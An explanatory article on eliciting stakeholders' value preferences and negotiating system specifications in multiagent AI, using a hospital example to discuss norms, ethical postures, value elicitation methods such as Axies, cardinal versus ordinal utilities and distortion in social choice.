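# Eliciting Stakeholders' Value Preferences and Negotiating System Specifications in Multiagent AI

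## What stakeholders must agree on when a multiagent system is designed

A multiagent system is a computer system in which several software agents act for different people or organisations. In a hospital, one agent might book operating theatres while another releases patient records to outside doctors. Researchers call the whole arrangement a sociotechnical system. It includes the people and organisations, the agents and data that serve them, and the rules they share. The people who will live under those rules often want different ones. Research on how to reach a common set draws on three older fields: preference elicitation (methods for learning what people prefer), social choice theory (the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision) and automated negotiation (software that bargains for its owner).

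### A hospital with three priorities

*Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital where three parties have a stake in how patient records are handled. The hospital administration puts patient safety above privacy and national security, so it wants physicians to treat patients. The legal department puts privacy first, so it wants physicians to keep sensitive information to themselves unless the patient consents. A government agency puts national security first, so it wants its officers to have access to patients' information.

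On an ordinary day, a hospital can meet all three requirements. In a medical emergency, restrictions on sharing sensitive information among physicians may slow treatment, so the administration's requirement conflicts with the legal department's. If a patient is involved in a national security case, physicians may have to pass information to government officers, which puts the legal department in conflict with the agency. The parties can't resolve either conflict by deleting a faulty rule, because they have to decide how much privacy to give up for how much safety or security, and they weigh these things differently.

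*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation with an interest in the system's specification or operation. A principal is a stakeholder who also acts in the running system, and an agent is the software that acts for a principal. When a hospital transfers a patient between departments, the nurse and the physician are principals. The patient has an interest in the outcome but generally makes no decisions in the system, and so is only a stakeholder. One definition in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) counts everyone an AI system affects, even indirectly, as a stakeholder. The choice of definition matters because people it leaves out will not be asked for their preferences.

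A goal is something a stakeholder wants the system to achieve, such as treating patients. A value is an abstract standard that gives reasons for action, such as safety or privacy. A value preference is a person's judgement that one value matters more than another in a given context, and it can reverse when the context changes. Murukannaiah and colleagues imagine Charlie, a visually impaired man who prefers safety to privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, the agent does not need to give up privacy.

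### Norms and accountability

A physician cannot determine what to do from a shared value alone. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) model norms computationally as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. Conduct either complies with a norm or violates it, but it can promote a value to varying degrees.

In everyday speech a norm is a custom. Aydoğan and colleagues use the word in a legal sense, for an expectation to which one party can hold another. They write each norm as

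t(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

where t is the type: c for a commitment, p for a prohibition, a for an authorization. The subject and object are the two parties. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the action or state that the norm concerns. An antecedent of "true" means that the norm applies unconditionally. The hospital yields one norm of each type.

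| Norm | Meaning | Who is accountable to whom |
|---|---|---|
| c(physician, hospital administration, true, treat) | Physicians commit to the administration to treat patients. | The physician to the administration, if treatment fails to happen |
| p(physician, hospital administration, true, disclose information) | The administration prohibits physicians from disclosing patient information. | The physician to the administration, if a disclosure happens |
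| a(government officer, hospital administration, case, access patient information) | The administration authorizes officers to access patient information once they present a case for it. | The administration to the officer, if the officer presents a case and still cannot get access |

An authorization in this sense reverses the direction of accountability. It obliges the party that granted it to support its use, so an officer with a valid case has a claim against the hospital. A simple permission leaves the holder free to act but obliges no one to help, so nobody can violate it.

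The notation also shows where a rule differs from what a party wants. The legal department wants the prohibition but is not a party to it, so it has no standing under the norm to hold a physician accountable. The prohibition is also stricter than the department's requirement, which allows disclosure when the patient consents. A closer translation would make the absence of consent the antecedent.

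The software determines whether the prohibition and the authorization conflict. The hospital can honour both norms if officers can open the records themselves, but if they can get a record only through a physician, honouring the authorization requires the physician to break the prohibition. The specification that stakeholders must finally agree on therefore covers technical capabilities as well as norms. *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) likewise divides a sociotechnical system into two tiers and places control mechanisms in the technical one.

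### The 2020 research agenda

Murukannaiah and colleagues proposed a research programme and reported no experiments. They objected that work on AI ethics mostly studied single agents, such as a car facing a hypothetical crash, and left out the society around them. They posed six questions about how to represent a sociotechnical system, how its agents should decide, how to verify and simulate a specification, and how to elicit what it should contain.

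The two elicitation questions are how an agent can learn the value preferences of its user, or principal, and how stakeholders can create a specification that accords with their own value preferences. The authors thought it "likely to be futile" to ask people directly which values they prefer, citing experiments in which people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas did not predict what they did in real life. They proposed that an agent instead observe what its principal does, whether the principal approves of the agent's actions, and whether other principals reward or punish those actions. Dismissing direct questions as probably futile is a strong conclusion to draw from trolley-problem research, which concerns rare and extreme choices. A legal department that ranks privacy first may be accurately describing its settled policy.

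To create a specification, they proposed that stakeholders negotiate by exchanging offers, each of which is a complete specification. A stakeholder considers how an offer serves its preferred values, then accepts it, rejects it or makes a counteroffer. They restricted the task to stakeholders "with conflicting requirements but similar value preferences". The hospital is a harder case because its three parties disagree about the values themselves. Aydoğan and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2020 agenda, addressed such disagreement with their negotiation framework, Nova, but tested it with only two parties.

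Murukannaiah and colleagues also called for a formal language that can express value preferences "as ordinals or as cardinal values". An ordinal preference gives only an order, such as the legal department ranking privacy above safety. A cardinal preference uses numbers whose differences are meaningful, such as a weight of 0.6 for privacy and 0.2 for safety. The description of the hospital gives less than a full ranking, since it names each party's top value but doesn't order the other two. It therefore doesn't show whether the legal department would rather yield to a doctor or to a government officer. Murukannaiah and colleagues also warned that, in general, one cannot read value preferences as expected utilities, which is the usual shortcut in game theory.

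*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports a "crucial gap", a lack of negotiation frameworks that cover ethical values as well as price. That claim is too broad because it overlooks Nova. It is better supported for the narrower problem the paper goes on to describe, in which systems negotiate over several conflicting and changing values while they run.

### Utilitarian and egalitarian postures

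Choosing a specification requires a principle for balancing stakeholders' preferences, even when all of those preferences are known. Murukannaiah and colleagues call this principle an ethical posture. An individual posture governs how one agent responds to the preferences of the people its actions affect. A systemic posture governs how designers write the specification in light of all the stakeholders' preferences. Murukannaiah and colleagues give two examples of systemic postures: a utilitarian posture, which maximises total welfare regardless of how evenly it is distributed, and an egalitarian posture, which minimises the disparity between stakeholders in how far the system satisfies their preferences.

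Suppose the hospital is considering three specifications, and each party can score them from 0 to 10 on a common scale. Under the first, physicians share records freely among themselves in emergencies and government officers get no records. Under the second, a committee must approve every disclosure, which slows treatment and investigations and still exposes records to the committee. The third allows sharing in emergencies and gives officers access when they present a case.

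| Specification | Administration | Legal department | Agency | Total | Gap between best and worst off | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency sharing only | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Committee approval | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Emergency sharing and access by case | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |

A utilitarian designer picks emergency sharing only, and a strict egalitarian picks the committee, even though every party scores higher with access by case than with the committee. Access by case is also best for the worst-off party, a criterion that people easily confuse with equality. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) measures total welfare, the minimum and equality separately. It reports that simulated societies of agents guided by the philosopher John Rawls's ideas had higher social welfare, a higher minimum experience and less disparity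 than societies of baseline agents. The hospital scores show that these three measures don't always improve together.

The scores depend on a decision about what counts as welfare. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) surveyed the ethical principles that computer scientists use and found that applying any of them requires a definition of welfare. Murukannaiah and colleagues define it as the satisfaction of preferences. Other candidates are income, or the ability and resources to do certain things. The 2020 agenda assumes that the systemic posture is stated in advance but doesn't specify who states it. (The survey misreports Murukannaiah and colleagues' egalitarian posture as maximising disparity, when it minimises it.) In the hospital, the choice of posture could decide the outcome, and the agency has good reason to resist the utilitarian one.

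### Three meanings of "acceptable"

Murukannaiah and colleagues want stakeholders to reach an "acceptable" specification but do not define the word. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the useful question about an AI system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Researchers have given three different answers to how much alignment is enough.

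Aydoğan and colleagues treat a specification as acceptable when every party accepts it. Their negotiations succeed only if all agents agree before a shared deadline, and any agent can walk away. This test is easy to apply and gives each party a veto. But a party's acceptance also reflects the deadline and the prospect of no agreement. The questionnaire after their experiment included an option for participants to report that they had accepted an offer that fell short of their own minimum condition.

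Other researchers ask whether the result lies within a tolerance that each party has stated. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) does this for value systems, which combine a person's weights for a set of values with their scores for how well each option serves each value. Each agent sets bounds on how far a group's weights and scores may deviate from its own. Leaving scores aside, suppose the administration weights safety, privacy and security at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the legal department weights them at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The midpoint, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), lies at a straight-line distance of about 0.28 from each. It is acceptable if both tolerate a deviation of 0.3, but if both tolerate only 0.25, no set of weights will satisfy them. The method would then place the two in separate groups, each with its own value system, which is little help to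 a hospital that needs one disclosure rule for everybody.

Sileno and Zurek apply the tolerance to outcomes instead. Each agent has a minimum threshold for every value, and an obligation is strongly acceptable to the agent if the required action meets all of them, strongly unacceptable if it meets none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. A duty to share records in emergencies might meet the legal department's threshold for safety but not for privacy. It would then be weakly acceptable, no matter how far it fell below the privacy threshold. They also distinguish following a norm from endorsing it, so the department might comply with the duty while still thinking it wrong.

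Political philosophers tend to focus on the procedure for choosing principles. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) seeks a fair way to choose them given that reasonable people disagree about values. The ideal process would give no party an arbitrary advantage and would include the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) goes further, arguing that AI should be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) bases the authority of shared standards on the fair and impartial agreement of suitably placed rational actors. These actors may be hypothetical, so a real stakeholder, such as a legal department, can fairly object that it never agreed to the standards.

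Small details can determine whether a procedure is fair. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) describes a machine that reaches moral decisions by combining the norms of several stakeholders. If the manufacturer and the legal system must submit their norms first, a user who has seen them can tailor their own to gain an unfair advantage. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that any formal method alone can settle a specification. They want deliberation and a channel for stakeholders to challenge the grounds of an apparent consensus.

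These tests can give different results for the same rule. A two-to-one vote in the hospital might follow a procedure that all three parties consider fair and still impose a rule far outside the legal department's tolerance. A rule that one party drafted in private could still fall within everyone's tolerance.

### From values to rules

Specifying a system starts with stakeholders' goals and the values behind them. Analysts then record each person's value preferences as a ranking or as weights, and designers can combine these into collective preferences. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call the work up to this point value inference, and divide it into identifying values, estimating each person's value system and aggregating the results. Someone must then translate the collective preferences into norms and technical capabilities, because a weighting of safety, privacy and security does not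 specify who may open which record. Alternatively, the parties can keep their separate preferences and negotiate over the norms directly. With either approach, an early mistake can affect the specification even if every later step is done correctly. If an analyst wrongly records that the legal department would rather yield to the agency than to the administration, the hospital may end up with easy access for officers and slow access for emergency physicians.

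## Drawing out stakeholders' goals and the values behind them

Before anyone can rank values such as safety and privacy, designers have to find out whom the system affects, what those people want from it and which values lie behind those wants. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) describes identifying the values as the first step of value inference, followed by estimation and aggregation. The evidence is what people do and the reasons they give for it, since an action alone rarely reveals the value behind it.

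A value missing from the list cannot be ranked, so Liscio and colleagues want stakeholders to check the results of value inference. They imagine an online consultation on COVID-19 regulations in which the value system inferred for one participant, Amber, differs noticeably from the group's. Her software agent looks for the cause. If the list lacks a value she cares about, value identification needs another round. If the software has drawn the wrong conclusion from her behaviour, the agent can ask her why she voted for a particular proposal. Amber may also dispute that she differs from the group, in which case the way individual value systems were aggregated needs to be checked again. If she still differs after these checks, the difference is accepted.

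They proposed this loop without testing it. Amber's distance from the group triggers the check on her, so the loop would miss an error that made her look typical. People with unusual values would also face the most questions.

### Finding the people affected

Value sensitive design is a family of methods, under development since the mid-1990s, for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. In a project on a phone app for bus passengers, the analysis identified bus drivers as key indirect stakeholders. The same person can be both, as when a city planner who uses a simulation to evaluate transport plans also lives where the plans will take effect.

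Indirect stakeholders are easy to miss, and it is hard to know when to stop adding them. Murukannaiah and colleagues count even a library as a stakeholder in a system that decides when phones ring, because the library wants its visitors' phones to stay silent. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many indirect groups as they can, then prioritize those the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. Designers should also explain why they left a group out.

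*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) draws attention to people in a passive role, such as loan applicants whom a bank assesses with AI. A designer who consults only the system's users, in this case the loan officers, will miss the applicants. Inviting people to take part may not be enough. Low-level employees, such as assembly-line workers, often have little control over a system's design or use, and Friedman and colleagues want designers to give them ways to raise concerns with as little risk as possible.

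### Interviews and scenarios

Stakeholders tend to talk about features they like or dislike, and an interviewer can uncover the values behind these preferences by asking "Why?" more than once. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who objects to a video system that would let relatives keep an eye on their home. When asked why, the person doesn't mind the family knowing that there are visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why again, the person replies that there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a conflict between reassuring the family, which the person also wants to do, and controlling what the family learns. The second shows that the value at stake is privacy.

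They warn against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?", because people have ideas about a topic that they can't readily put into words. Asking about an everyday event or a hypothetical situation usually works better. A hypothetical case can reveal which values people reason with, which is all the interviewer needs to learn at this stage, even though Murukannaiah and colleagues cited evidence that answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict behaviour.

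Designers can also write value scenarios, short stories about how a technology might change people's lives over time. One research team wrote roughly 20 scenarios about phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers. In one, a father secretly installs a tracker on his 14-year-old son's phone and learns a lot about the boy's best friend, including things the friend's own parents probably don't know. The scenario shows that the app affects the friend, whom a list of its users would have left out.

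These methods give detailed answers, but Liscio and colleagues point out that they usually involve few stakeholders and need human moderators, which limits their scale. Designers can also mistake their own values for the project's. One land-use simulation team favoured protecting the environment, although the project was supposed to treat economic development even-handedly. The team scheduled regular design reviews to guard against this.

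### General inventories and the problem of context

A designer can start from a ready-made list of values instead of interviewing stakeholders. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise: tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence. He arranges them in a circle, with related values, such as conformity and tradition, side by side and conflicting ones, such as conformity and self-direction, opposite each other. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals' priorities differ substantially, although the average priorities of most societies follow a similar order. A population average is therefore a poor substitute for asking the stakeholders of a particular system.

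A ready-made list of values helps designers get started and can make values a legitimate topic in organisations that don't usually discuss them. Friedman and colleagues add that any such list is incomplete and may crowd out values that matter just as much. A list also leaves out context. If Charlie, the visually impaired traveller, answered only a single general survey question about whether he prefers safety or privacy, his agent would act wrongly either when he travels alone or when a trusted friend is with him.

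Charlie's case also shows that contexts are hard to define. Travelling with and without the friend are two separate contexts, though "travelling" could describe both. Each new context adds three comparisons, because three values make three pairs, so ten contexts would require thirty.

Context affects which values belong on the list, as well as their order. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) defines a context-specific value as one that applies to a particular context and is defined specifically for it. On social media, for example, privacy applies and can mean control over how others collect, process and spread one's information, while physical health probably doesn't apply.

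### How Axies builds a list

Axies is a method for a small group of people to derive context-specific values from what the public has written, with help from software. Liscio and colleagues tried it on opinions from two Dutch consultations held in spring 2020, in which residents chose between policy options and could explain their choices. A consultation on lifting COVID-19 restrictions produced 59,461 opinions, and one on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân produced 3,221. Software translated the opinions into English because some of the people annotating them weren't fluent in Dutch.

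In the exploration phase, each annotator works alone. The software represents every opinion as a list of 768 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lie close together. It then shows the annotator the unread opinion that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among the opinions anyone in the group has read and the values this annotator has named. This way, the group doesn't have to read thousands of near-duplicates. An annotator who reads "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona" might add the value "mental health", with "loneliness" as a keyword. Annotators stop when several new opinions in a row haven't led them to change their lists.

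In the consolidation phase, the annotators pool their lists. The software presents the two most similar values first, and the people who named them explain what they meant. The group then merges the pair, rewords one or both, or leaves them as they are. After the pairs, the annotators check the list against five general features of values that Schwartz describes and write a defining goal for each value. For "economic prosperity", the goal was "Being able to pay and afford what you need".

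Six values researchers (four graduate students and two postdocs) applied the method in two groups of three. Each exploration took a little over an hour on average and each consolidation just under two, so each list took about nine person-hours. The groups found 11 and 9 values for COVID-19, and 14 and 13 for energy.

Two graduate students with a policy background then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They did not know which list each value came from. They rated the COVID-19 values much higher for COVID-19 policy than for energy policy, and the energy values the other way round. Another 52 online workers found the values clear, giving average scores of 4.41 out of 5 for COVID-19 and 4.11 for energy.

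The evidence that different annotators would reach the same list is weaker. Online workers labelled the same 100 opinions per topic with the values from each group's list. They applied every value in one list to at least some of the same opinions as a value in the other, but a single shared opinion was enough to count. One group's COVID-19 list included "nuclear family" and "care", while the other's included "conformity" and "acceptance of misbehavior", so a designer would ask citizens different questions depending on which list they used.

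*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) compared the same Axies lists with Schwartz's ten values. The policy raters found the Axies values more useful in their own contexts. Online workers found Schwartz's values as clear as the COVID-19 values and clearer than the energy values, but they applied the Axies values to opinions more often. They also agreed more about where the Axies values applied, though agreement was low for every list. The policy raters were the same two people as in 2021, but their views of individual values shifted. In 2021, they gave "care" and "representation" low scores for their own contexts. In the later study, they gave four values low scores, including "representation" but not "care".

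Neither study compared Axies with a version without the software, so it isn't known how much the selection of opinions helps. The annotators are a more serious limitation. All six were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. They decided which values the public's text expressed, and the residents who wrote it never got to correct the list. Liscio and colleagues likewise wrote in 2023 that the method involves stakeholders "only passively". The choice of text also leaves people out. According to the 2022 study, a list drawn from residents' opinions may not capture the values of healthcare providers.

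### One word, several meanings

People who accept the same list of values may still mean different things by the same word. Osman (2025) points out in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that economists have many formulas for measuring income inequality alone, including the Gini index and the Palma ratio. The Palma ratio compares the income of the richest tenth with that of the poorest 40 per cent, so moving money from richer to poorer people within the middle half lowers the Gini index but leaves the Palma ratio unchanged. Two stakeholders who both put equality first could therefore disagree about whether such a transfer promotes it.

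The same thing could happen in the hospital. Even if the administration came to rank privacy first, as the legal department does, the two could still want different rules for emergencies. The administration might take privacy to mean keeping records away from outsiders, while the legal department takes it to mean sharing nothing without the patient's consent. Friedman and colleagues recommend writing a working definition of a few sentences for each key value, and the defining goals in Axies serve a similar purpose.

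Osman and collaborators at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona are trying to learn definitions from examples. Each example gives a patient's condition, an action and the patient's condition afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. For each principle, an algorithm then searches for the formula that best fits the doctors' answers. The 2025 paper describes the study as ongoing and gives no results. A best-fitting formula could hide disagreement among the doctors. It would also record what doctors mean by a patient's autonomy, which may differ from what patients mean.

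### From values to requirements

Designers then have to turn goals and values into requirements that software can follow. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) does this in four stages: elicitation, modelling, analysis and negotiation. Its example is a network of body sensors that tracks a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies.

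During elicitation, stakeholders say what the system should do, which principles it should respect and how it should adapt when circumstances change. Analysts translate each principle into a proxy, something concrete enough for a system to act on. For autonomy, the proxy is the patient's consent, which may cover all vital signs or only some. During modelling, analysts record each goal with its source, its principle, a definition in plain language and a formula. The consent goal reads "Restrict monitoring to patient-authorized vital signs only". Its formula amounts to this, for every sensor s:

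(consent is full and s is not authorised) ⇒ do not monitor s

The formula is narrower than the sentence because it applies only when consent is full. By itself, it sets no limit once a patient switches to partial consent, which is when a limit matters most.

In the analysis stage, software converts the goals into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that" and searches them for conflicts. It found one for a patient who switches to partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. One rule required the tracking to stop and another required it to go ahead.

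For negotiation, Silva Junior and colleagues separate non-negotiable constraints such as safety and certification (hard ethics) from values that allow trade-offs, such as privacy, autonomy and fairness (soft ethics). Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data, change how the sensors transmit it, and drop the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

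The session showed that a conflict report can help people find a compromise, but no patient took part. Three technical specialists decided that sensors could keep collecting data after a patient narrowed their consent. The process allowed this because it treats privacy and autonomy as negotiable, even though the consent goal cites data-protection regulations among its sources. The hospital's legal department would probably have called consent a hard constraint.

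Patients would have more power under value dams and flows, one of the methods that Friedman and colleagues survey. Designers first discard any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour the remaining options that many people like. If a few patients strongly objected to sensors that keep recording against their wishes, the engineers would have to find another solution.

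## Rankings or numbers: how value preferences are recorded and what rankings leave out

Designers who use value dams need to know which stakeholders strongly object to an option. A ranking doesn't show this, because the option a person puts last may be intolerable or just the least good of several acceptable ones. Numbers can record the difference, but they are harder to give and rest on more assumptions. Analysts face this choice between rankings and numbers both when they record people's preferences among values, such as privacy and safety, and when they record preferences among candidate specifications.

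### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Analysts can write an ordinal preference in numbers, but the numbers show only the order of the options, so any increasing transformation leaves the preference unchanged. In the example of the three hospital specifications, the administration gave 9 to emergency sharing only, 7 to access by case and 3 to committee approval. Squaring these scores gives 81, 49 and 9, which express the same ordinal preference.

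If the scores are cardinal, their differences count too. The administration's score falls by 2 from its first choice to its second and by 4 from its second to its third, so the second drop matters twice as much to it. Squaring destroys that information, because the drops become 32 and 40. Only positive affine transformations preserve it. They multiply every score by the same positive number and add the same constant:

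u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0

Doubling the scores and adding 1 gives 19, 15 and 7. The drops are now 4 and 8, still in the ratio of one to two.

Because of this freedom, an analyst can always set a person's best option at 1 and their worst at 0. The position of the options in between then shows how strong the preferences are. Here are three possible administrations, all with the same ranking:

| Administration | Emergency sharing only | Access by case | Committee approval |
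|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly distinguishes its top two | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Sees equal steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cares almost only about its favourite | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first administration could accept access by case and lose almost nothing, while the third would lose nearly as much from it as from the committee.

### Ways to elicit numbers

The method with the firmest theory behind it comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of a cardinal utility. An interviewer can find that utility by asking about gambles. For example, the interviewer asks whether the administration would rather have access by case for certain, or a gamble that yields emergency sharing with probability p and committee approval otherwise, and varies p until the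 administration has no preference. If emergency sharing has a utility of 1 and committee approval a utility of 0, the gamble's expected utility is p, so the utility of access by case is also p. If the administration's scores of 9, 7 and 3 are accurate, it should be indifferent at p = 2/3.

Answering the lottery question requires people to reason carefully about probabilities in a gamble over hospital rules that nobody would ever run. The conditions can also fail. Continuity, for example, requires some gamble between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle option. A legal department that treats patient consent as a hard constraint would refuse any gamble with a chance of violating it, however small, so no value of p would make the department indifferent between the gamble and the middle option.

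Ratings are quicker because people just score each option, say from 0 to 10, but they have to keep the meaning of a point constant, and one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 8. Point allocation gives each person 100 points to divide among the values. The legal department might give 60 to privacy and 20 each to safety and security. This forces trade-offs, since each extra point for one value is taken from another, but it doesn't specify how much privacy or safety is at stake.

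Swing weighting makes those amounts explicit. The interviewer describes a specification that is as bad as possible on every value: any employee can open any record, emergency treatment starts ten minutes late, and officers never get access. The legal department chooses the value it would most like to move from its worst level to its best, and gives that swing 100 points. Suppose it chooses privacy, and gives 50 points to removing the delay and 50 to letting officers in. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the worst delay had been an hour, the department would probably have given the safety swing more points, even though its values were the same. Saying that "privacy matters twice as much as safety" therefore means little without specifying how much of each. The method takes longer than point allocation, and people have to imagine specifications that nobody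 has proposed.

Analysts usually multiply each value's weight by a score for how well a specification serves that value, then add up the results. This sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two values doesn't depend on the level of a third. It would fail if the legal department cared about officers' access only when patients' consent was missing.

### Comparing one party's numbers with another's

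A utilitarian designer adds up the parties' scores. But multiplying all the administration's scores by ten makes them dominate every total without changing the administration's preferences. The designer must therefore also assume that a one-unit gain on one party's scale counts as much as a one-unit gain on another's, which no interview with a single party can establish.

Researchers usually settle the matter by convention. Some rescale each person's utilities so that they sum to 1, and others rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The two conventions can choose different specifications, as they do with the hospital scores:

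| Specification | Total on the original scale | Total if each party's scores sum to 1 | Total if each party's scores run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency sharing only | 18 | 1.12 | 2.00 |
| Committee approval | 9 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Emergency sharing and access by case | 16 | 1.19 | 1.87 |

The agency's original scores add up to 9 and the administration's to 19. Making both sum to 1 more than doubles the weight of the agency's points relative to the administration's, which is enough to give officers access. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes this kind of rescaling as a way to give all voters equal influence. Choosing to rescale is a judgement about fairness that the agency and the legal department would have reason to argue about. Avoiding that judgement also has a drawback, because Arrow's theorem, which limits what any method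 of combining rankings can achieve, still applies to cardinal utilities if they can't be compared between people.

### The case for each

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) explains that social choice theory mostly uses rankings because people find it easier to compare options than to score them. People may not even know their own numerical utilities. Rankings also limit exaggeration. A party that scores options from 0 to 10 can help its favourite by giving everything else a 0, whereas a party that ranks them can only change the order. The paper reports that for some problems, including dividing a budget among projects, rankings alone are enough to achieve essentially the best results possible with randomised methods that give people no reason to lie.

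Analysts need numbers to assess trade-offs between values. Suppose a consent rule scores 10 for privacy and 2 each for safety and security, while case-by-case access scores 5 for privacy and 8 each for the other two. A legal department that gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each prefers the rule that always requires consent, by 6.8 to 6.2. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it prefers case-by-case access, by 6.8 to 5.2. Both sets of weights rank privacy first, so an analyst who knew only the ranking could not tell which rule the department preferred. Analysts also need numbers to compute total welfare, which the utilitarian posture requires.

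Murukannaiah and colleagues allowed for both rankings and numbers in the 2020 agenda. Their warning against reading value preferences as expected utilities is a single sentence in a discussion of how to verify a specification, but they also wanted agents to negotiate without predefined utility functions. The legal department's hard constraint supports the warning, and so does Charlie's changing preference between safety and privacy, which no single set of weights could capture.

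Later work, such as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method for reaching agreement on value systems, still uses weights. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2020 warning, because a weight can express how much of one value a person would trade for another when the outcomes are certain, while an expected utility also describes how they treat risk. The warning applies fully once an agent uses such weights to choose between gambles, for example when it decides whether to share a record that might not be needed.

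### Distortion

If a designer wants to maximise total welfare but has only rankings, how much can go wrong? The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to answer this. Suppose n people have non-negative utilities for m options, and each person's utilities sum to 1. The social welfare SW(x) of an option x is the sum of everyone's utilities for it. A voting rule f sees only the rankings that these utilities produce, and returns a winner w. Its distortion is

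dist(f) = the largest possible value of [max over x of SW(x)] / SW(w)

where "largest possible" covers every set of utilities that people might have. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds.) A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option, and a distortion of 3 guarantees at least a third of the best achievable welfare.

Suppose 100 hospital employees vote on two specifications, A and B. Fifty-one have utilities of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, so they barely care which wins. The other 49 have utilities of 0 for A and 1 for B. Majority rule picks A, whose welfare is 51 × 0.51 = 26.01. B's welfare is 51 × 0.49 + 49 × 1 = 73.99, about 2.84 times as much. The ballots would look the same if A's supporters felt strongly and B's only weakly, but A would then be the better choice by a similar margin.

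With two options, the ratio can't exceed 3. At least half the voters prefer the winner, and each of them must value it at 1/2 or more, so its welfare is at least n/4. All utilities sum to n, which leaves at most 3n/4 for the loser. Anshelevich and colleagues give an example with evenly divided voters in which the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 3.

Distortion takes the utilitarian posture for granted, so a low distortion offers no assurance to a stakeholder who cares about the worst-off party.

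### More options, larger losses

Losses can be much larger with many options. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) shows why with an example election. In a version with 100 people and eleven specifications, each of the first ten specifications is the first choice of ten people, and everybody ranks the eleventh, a compromise, second.

A rule that picks the compromise might produce zero welfare, because everyone may value their favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. If the rule instead picks one of the ten favourites, that option's supporters may value every option at 1/11, while the other 90 people value their own favourite and the compromise at 1/2 each. The winner then has a welfare of about 0.91 and the compromise about 45.9, a ratio of 50.5. The designer cannot tell from the rankings which of these situations is real.

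For deterministic rules, which always return the same winner for the same rankings, the best achievable distortion grows in proportion to m². Plurality, which picks the option with the most first places, achieves this rate. Its winner has at least n/m supporters, each of whom values it at 1/m or more, so its welfare is at least n/m². No option's welfare can exceed n, so plurality's distortion is at most m², or 121 with eleven options.

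The Borda rule does worse by this measure. It gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0. In the example, the compromise gets 900 points and no other option can get more than 820, so Borda picks the compromise. Because the compromise may be worth nothing to anyone, Borda's distortion is unbounded. Still, most people would consider an option that everybody ranks second out of eleven a reasonable choice. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) consider it a major drawback of the classical framework that it favors plurality, which social choice theorists widely disregard, over Borda.

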